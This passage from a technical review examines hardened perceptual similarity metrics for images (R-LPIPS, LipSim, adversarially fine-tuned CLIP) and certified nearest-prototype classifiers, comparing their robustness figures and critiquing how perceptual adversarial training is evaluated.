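The L∞ version, which the researchers adopted as the standard R-LPIPS, recovers about a quarter of the 9.9 points that LPIPS loses under the L∞ attack. On average, it agrees with people only slightly less than LPIPS does, but its score on ordinary editing distortions, including warps and colour shifts, falls from 74.6% to 70.9%.

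The scores under attack are probably too high. An attacker who can change both copies can also leave one alone, so attacking both should be at least as effective as attacking one. But the L∞ version scored 62.5% when the attack changed both copies and 60.9% when it changed only x₁, so the search must have missed some successful changes.

An attack that searched for large LPIPS distances within an L∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13 levels out of 255) moved nearly all the ImageNet-100 validation images to an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from their originals. R-LPIPS gave the same altered images very small distances, and its values stayed well below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS directly.

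This comparison has two weaknesses. The paper describes changes of this size as nearly imperceptible, but participants in the Mechanical Turk study noticed 39% of L∞ attacks at only 8 levels. Some of the large LPIPS distances may therefore have been accurate. The two metrics may also have different scales. If training halved every channel weight, every distance (with the square root) would halve, including the distance between unrelated pictures. The metric would rank images as before, but fewer attacks would reach 0.5. Kettunen and colleagues had avoided this problem by dividing each distance by the average distance between different images.

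### PAT classifiers under R-PPGD and R-LPA

The same researchers used R-LPIPS in the two perceptual attacks on classifiers, PPGD and LPA, and named the new versions R-PPGD and R-LPA. They tested PAT classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.5 for both metrics.

| Attack | Accuracy of self-bounded PAT | Accuracy of AlexNet PAT |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 13.1% | 26.6% |
| R-PPGD | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| LPA | 2.1% | 9.8% |
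| R-LPA | 0.0% | 0.2% |

*R-LPIPS* presents the new attacks as stronger. They would be stronger if R-LPIPS allows invisible changes that LPIPS wrongly excludes, since PAT never trained on those. But the same result could also occur if R-LPIPS gives smaller distances overall, because larger changes would then fit within its limit. The paper says its published examples look unaltered, but no participants judged them. Setting the two limits so that people notice changes in the same share of images under each metric would separate the explanations.

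### LipSim: a bound on how fast the distance can change

Resistance to one attack is no guarantee against a better one. LipSim, which the same five researchers published later in 2023, offers a guarantee based on the Lipschitz bound. A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every input x and every change δ,

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

LipSim's network has L = 1, so when an image changes, its embedding (the list of numbers the network computes for it) moves no further in L2 distance than the image does.

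Ghazanfari and colleagues built the network from 27 layers that each satisfy the bound, because a chain of such layers also satisfies it. Each layer subtracts a correction from its input. For a single number x, with a weight w and an offset b, the layer computes

$$x-\frac{2}{w}\max(0,\,wx+b)$$

The slope is 1 when wx + b is negative and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is positive, so the layer can reverse a change but never enlarge it.

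LipSim's final step shortens each embedding to length 1, which cannot increase the distance between two embeddings. Lengthening an embedding could increase it, so LipSim gives no answer if an embedding is shorter than 1 before this step. No image in NIGHTS, the dataset of human judgements used to tune DreamSim, had an embedding this short.

DreamSim's networks do not satisfy the bound, so the researchers trained the new network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS. The fine-tuning loss penalizes the metric unless it places the copy that people chose closer to the reference than the other copy by a set margin. DreamSim uses a margin of 0.05, while the LipSim versions use 0.2 to 0.5, because a wider gap is harder for an attacker to close.

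### The certificate and a numerical example

With embeddings of length 1, LipSim's distance is

$$d(x,y)=1-\langle f(x),f(y)\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. Suppose that LipSim ranks version A closer to the reference x than version B. Its margin is

$$M=d(x,B)-d(x,A)=\langle f(x),\,f(A)-f(B)\rangle$$

A change δ to the reference moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖₂. It can therefore reduce the margin by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the length of f(A) − f(B), and the ranking cannot reverse while ‖δ‖₂ is below

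$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(A)-f(B)\|_2}$$

For example, suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for the reference, (0.8, 0.6) for A and (0.6, −0.8) for B. The distances are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so M = 0.2. The embeddings of A and B are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so R ≈ 0.14. If B's embedding were (0.6, 0.8) instead, both distances would stay the same, but the embeddings of A and B would be only 0.28 apart and R would rise to 0.71. An attacker has more trouble reversing a ranking of two similar versions, because moving the reference changes both distances by nearly the same amount.

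A radius of 0.14, or 36/255, is the smallest limit in the published results. It lets an attacker change 1,296 of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour image by one level each. The table shows the share of NIGHTS examples on which LipSim agrees with people and provably keeps agreeing under any attack within each L2 limit.

| Margin in training | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
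|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.4 | 83.3% | 65.4% | 43.7% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

Even the version that agrees best with people scores 10.6 points below DreamSim's 96.2% and makes almost four times as many errors. Raising the margin increases the guarantees but lowers agreement by up to another 2.7 points.

LipSim resists actual attacks far better than its certificates guarantee. Ghazanfari and colleagues report 82.9% agreement under an L2 attack of size 0.5, slightly larger than 108/255, and 61.8% under an attack of size 3. However, only the certificates hold against every attack. In a later test by Croce and colleagues, the most robust published version of LipSim kept 53.1% agreement under an attack of size 3.

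The LipSim distance between two embeddings of length 1 is half their squared L2 distance. Given the bound, a pixel change of L2 length r can therefore produce a LipSim distance of at most r²/2. If PAT used a LipSim limit of 0.02, the set of changes allowed in training would include every pixel change up to an L2 length of 0.2.

The Lipschitz bound does not guarantee that visibly different images will be far apart under the metric. A network that gave every image the same embedding would also be 1-Lipschitz, and its distance between a dog and a wolf would be zero. LipSim distinguishes images because it was trained to imitate DreamSim, and no certificate covers how well it does so.

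### Robust CLIP models as metrics

Croce and colleagues achieved much greater robustness without losing agreement with human judgements of similarity. They started from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, and fine-tuned the image network on attacked ImageNet photographs. Each attack could change every pixel value by up to 4 levels. The initial training used no human similarity judgements. The distance between two images depends on the angle between their embeddings.

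They compared two ways to fine-tune the network. TeCoA uses labels, and trains the network to keep an attacked photograph closest to the right caption, such as "A photo of a dog". FARE needs no labels. It keeps the embedding of the attacked image close to the original network's embedding of the unaltered one:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

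The original network φ_orig stays fixed, so the new network φ learns to resist attacks without straying far from what CLIP already knew.

The next table gives each metric's agreement with human judgments on NIGHTS and BAPPS, first without an attack and then with attacks on the reference image. The attacks are limited to 4/255 in L∞ and 3 in L2. All the CLIP versions use ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional design.

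| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L∞ | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, margin 0.5 | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 5.8% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
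| CLIP with FARE, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

The paper's main table gives LipSim and R-LPIPS the same scores on attacked BAPPS images, which looks like a copying error. The 5.8% above is the average of LipSim's scores on the six test sets. The comparison includes R-LPIPS but not ordinary LPIPS.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy, and it reduced this CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 71.8% to 62.6% with FARE and 67.1% with TeCoA. Yet both versions matched human judgments more often than the original did. Croce and colleagues suggest that training against noise suppresses meaningless details and makes the network rely more on features that people also use.

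Their attacks are more convincing than those in *R-LPIPS*. Increasing the search from 100 to 1,000 steps did not change the FARE version's L∞ score and lowered its L2 score by only half a point. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found no further errors.

Under attack, R-LPIPS scored only 7.0% on BAPPS in this test, compared with 62.4% in its own paper, even though this test's L∞ limit was half as large. Part of the difference comes from scoring. The original 2AFC test gives partial credit for picking the less popular copy, whereas scores of zero are possible only if each answer counts as right or wrong. The later test also attacked enlarged images and changed the reference image, which affects its distance to both copies.

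BAPPS is the more relevant dataset for PAT because its distortions are blurs, noise, warps and colour shifts rather than changes in pose or the number of objects. On BAPPS, the best metric in the table kept only 30.2% under the L∞ attack. Scores on NIGHTS are high partly because the two versions differ more, which makes it harder for an attacker to reverse the metric's choice between them.

### Evidence from reconstructed images

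A hardened metric should also avoid assigning a small distance to images that look different. Croce and colleagues tested this by starting with an almost uniform grey image and changing it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result was noise that looked nothing like the photograph, although the similarity between the embeddings averaged 0.99 out of 1 over 100 photographs. With the robust versions of CLIP, the results were recognizable pictures with roughly the right objects, colours and layout.

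Other networks showed the same difference. An ordinary DINO network, which was not used in the search, gave the CLIP reconstructions an average similarity of 0.07 to their photographs and the FARE reconstructions 0.43. The search could change the image by far more than the 4 levels used in training, so this is evidence that the hardening also helps with changes larger than that limit.

Some of the reconstructions were mirrored or slightly shifted versions of the original. This is sensible for a metric of what a picture shows, but mirroring a photograph is a perceptible change. A limit based on such a metric may be less suited to PAT's perceptual threat model than to the looser goal of preserving the label a person would give.

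### A classifier with a guarantee under LPIPS

Researchers can also leave LPIPS unchanged and prove that a classifier withstands every change within an LPIPS limit. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) does this for a much simpler classifier than a ResNet-50. A nearest prototype classifier stores several reference points, called prototypes, for each class and gives an image the label of the closest one. Voráček and Hein's version measures distance with the same form of LPIPS that Laidlaw and colleagues used, which is based on AlexNet with equal weights and a square root.

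In this form, LPIPS is a straight-line distance, so a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose that the nearest prototype of the correct class is 0.6 away from an image, and the nearest prototype of any other class is 1.0 away. If an attacker moves the image by 0.2, the correct prototype is at most 0.8 away and the wrong one at least 0.8. No smaller change can alter the label. In general, the guaranteed radius is

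$$\frac{d(z,w_{\text{wrong}})-d(z,w_{\text{right}})}{2}$$

where z is the image and each w is the nearest prototype of its kind.

This bound is often too cautious, because it allows for an image that moves directly away from one prototype and directly towards the other. With straight-line distances, the points equally far from both prototypes form a flat boundary, and the distance to it is

$$\frac{d(z,w_{\text{wrong}})^2-d(z,w_{\text{right}})^2}{2\,\|w_{\text{wrong}}-w_{\text{right}}\|_2}$$

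If the two prototypes in the example are 0.8 apart, this gives (1.00 − 0.36) / 1.6 = 0.4, twice the first guarantee.

Voráček and Hein then extended the guarantee further by using two properties of LPIPS. Its AlexNet activations are never negative, and it scales them to a fixed length at every position. Many points on the flat boundary lack these properties, so no image can reach them. The proof ignores those points and computes a lower bound on the distance to the others. It still includes combinations of activations that no image produces, because checking for them would be intractable. The guarantee is therefore valid but smaller than it could be.

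Training moves the prototypes to increase the guaranteed radius, up to a cap that stops a few easy images from dominating. The prototypes are lists of activations and may not correspond to real pictures. On CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy. Voráček and Hein compare this with the AlexNet version of PAT, which had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under LPA at a limit of 0.5. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites the same comparison.

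The prototype classifier kept 70.3% accuracy under LPA. Its true accuracy within the limit is therefore between 40.5% and 70.3%, and a stronger attack may lower the upper figure. The comparison with PAT also depends on the scale of the two AlexNets, since Laidlaw and colleagues used one trained on CIFAR-10.

More basically, the prototype classifier uses the same activations that LPIPS compares, so an LPIPS limit restricts everything the classifier responds to. PAT's ResNet-50 lacked this protection when the distance was computed from AlexNet's activations.

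### Robust under LPIPS but not under pixel attacks

Voráček and Hein also attacked the prototype classifier with small pixel changes.

| L∞ limit | Accuracy | L2 limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

The AlexNet version of PAT kept 28.7% at the largest L∞ limit and 33.3% at the largest L2 limit. It therefore resists pixel noise but mostly fails under LPA, whereas the other classifier is robust within an LPIPS limit but fails under pixel noise. Voráček and Hein conclude that it is an open question whether robustness under LPIPS leads to robustness against other attacks.

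These results also show that an LPIPS limit that seems generous can still exclude many small pixel changes. A certified image keeps its label under every change within the limit, so any attack that succeeds on it must exceed the limit. The classifier is certified on 40.5% of the test images but correct on only 2% under L∞ changes of up to 4 levels, so for at least 38.5% of the images, some change of at most 4 levels exceeds the LPIPS limit. The same is true of an L2 change of 0.5 for at least 35.5% of the images. Both pixel limits are half those that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their CIFAR-10 tests.

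PAT's robustness to pixel noise is therefore unlikely to come from an LPIPS limit that covers such noise. PAT trains every weight of its network on altered images, which may make it resistant to small changes in general. The prototype classifier keeps AlexNet fixed, so it inherits AlexNet's sensitivity to noise. Voráček and Hein report no results for warping or recolouring, the two attacks on which PAT had its largest advantage.

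### Pixel limits inside the new metrics

The design of the hardened metrics looks circular, because each uses pixel distance to define which images should count as the same, and the failures of pixel distance were the original argument for LPIPS. R-LPIPS trains within L∞ or L2 limits, LipSim's certificates apply within L2 limits, and the robust CLIP models train within an L∞ limit.

A small pixel distance is good evidence that two images look alike, although a large one is poor evidence that they look different. Training a metric to ignore pixel changes within small L2 or L∞ limits can therefore correct real errors without making the metric agree with those norms on larger changes, where human judgements or a pretrained network can still determine the distance. The robust CLIP models support this view, since their agreement with human judgements improved.

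Sharif and colleagues had shown that large L_p changes can alter what people see. A metric trained to ignore all changes within a larger L_p limit would therefore learn to ignore some visible ones.

Small limits on pixel changes also exclude some of the changes that motivated PAT, such as one-pixel shifts. LipSim's certificates provide no useful guarantee for such shifts, and neither R-LPIPS nor the robust CLIP models trained on deliberate warps or recolouring.

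The published attacks on these metrics do not fill the gap. Croce and colleagues wanted a metric that withstands attacks it never trained on, and used L2 noise to represent them. But an L2 change of 3, spread evenly over a 224×224 image, shifts each value by about 2 levels, well within the 4 levels allowed in training. Only changes concentrated in fewer values exceed that limit. Attacking the metrics with StAdv and ReColorAdv would be a harder test and more relevant to PAT.

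### Training a classifier with a hardened metric

*R-LPIPS* proposes R-PAT, a version of PAT that uses R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS, but leaves it to future work. A limited search found no published test of R-PAT, or of any other classifier trained on attacks bounded by a hardened metric and then tested on held-out attacks, though one may exist.

Recent work has used attack-resistant metrics for tasks other than training robust classifiers. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses one to explain an existing classifier. It measures distance with the activations of adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and uses this distance to edit a picture gradually until the classifier changes its decision, so that people can see what the decision depends on.

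Two earlier experiments come closer. Addepalli and colleagues used LPIPS with an adversarially trained network and modestly improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but LPIPS was only a penalty within an L∞ limit. Self-bounded PAT also measures distance with a network that is undergoing adversarial training, but its effective limit differed from that of the AlexNet version, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the hardened distance itself helps.

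R-LPIPS would be the easiest metric to try, because it uses the same AlexNet as LPIPS and would add almost no computation. The robust CLIP models are better metrics, but they are much larger networks and would add far more computation, because Fast-LPA runs the distance network about twenty times for every training image. The CLIP models also take 224×224-pixel images, so researchers would have to enlarge CIFAR-10 images first. With either metric, they would have to choose the new limit by measuring how many changes people notice, because a limit of 0.5 means different things in different metrics.
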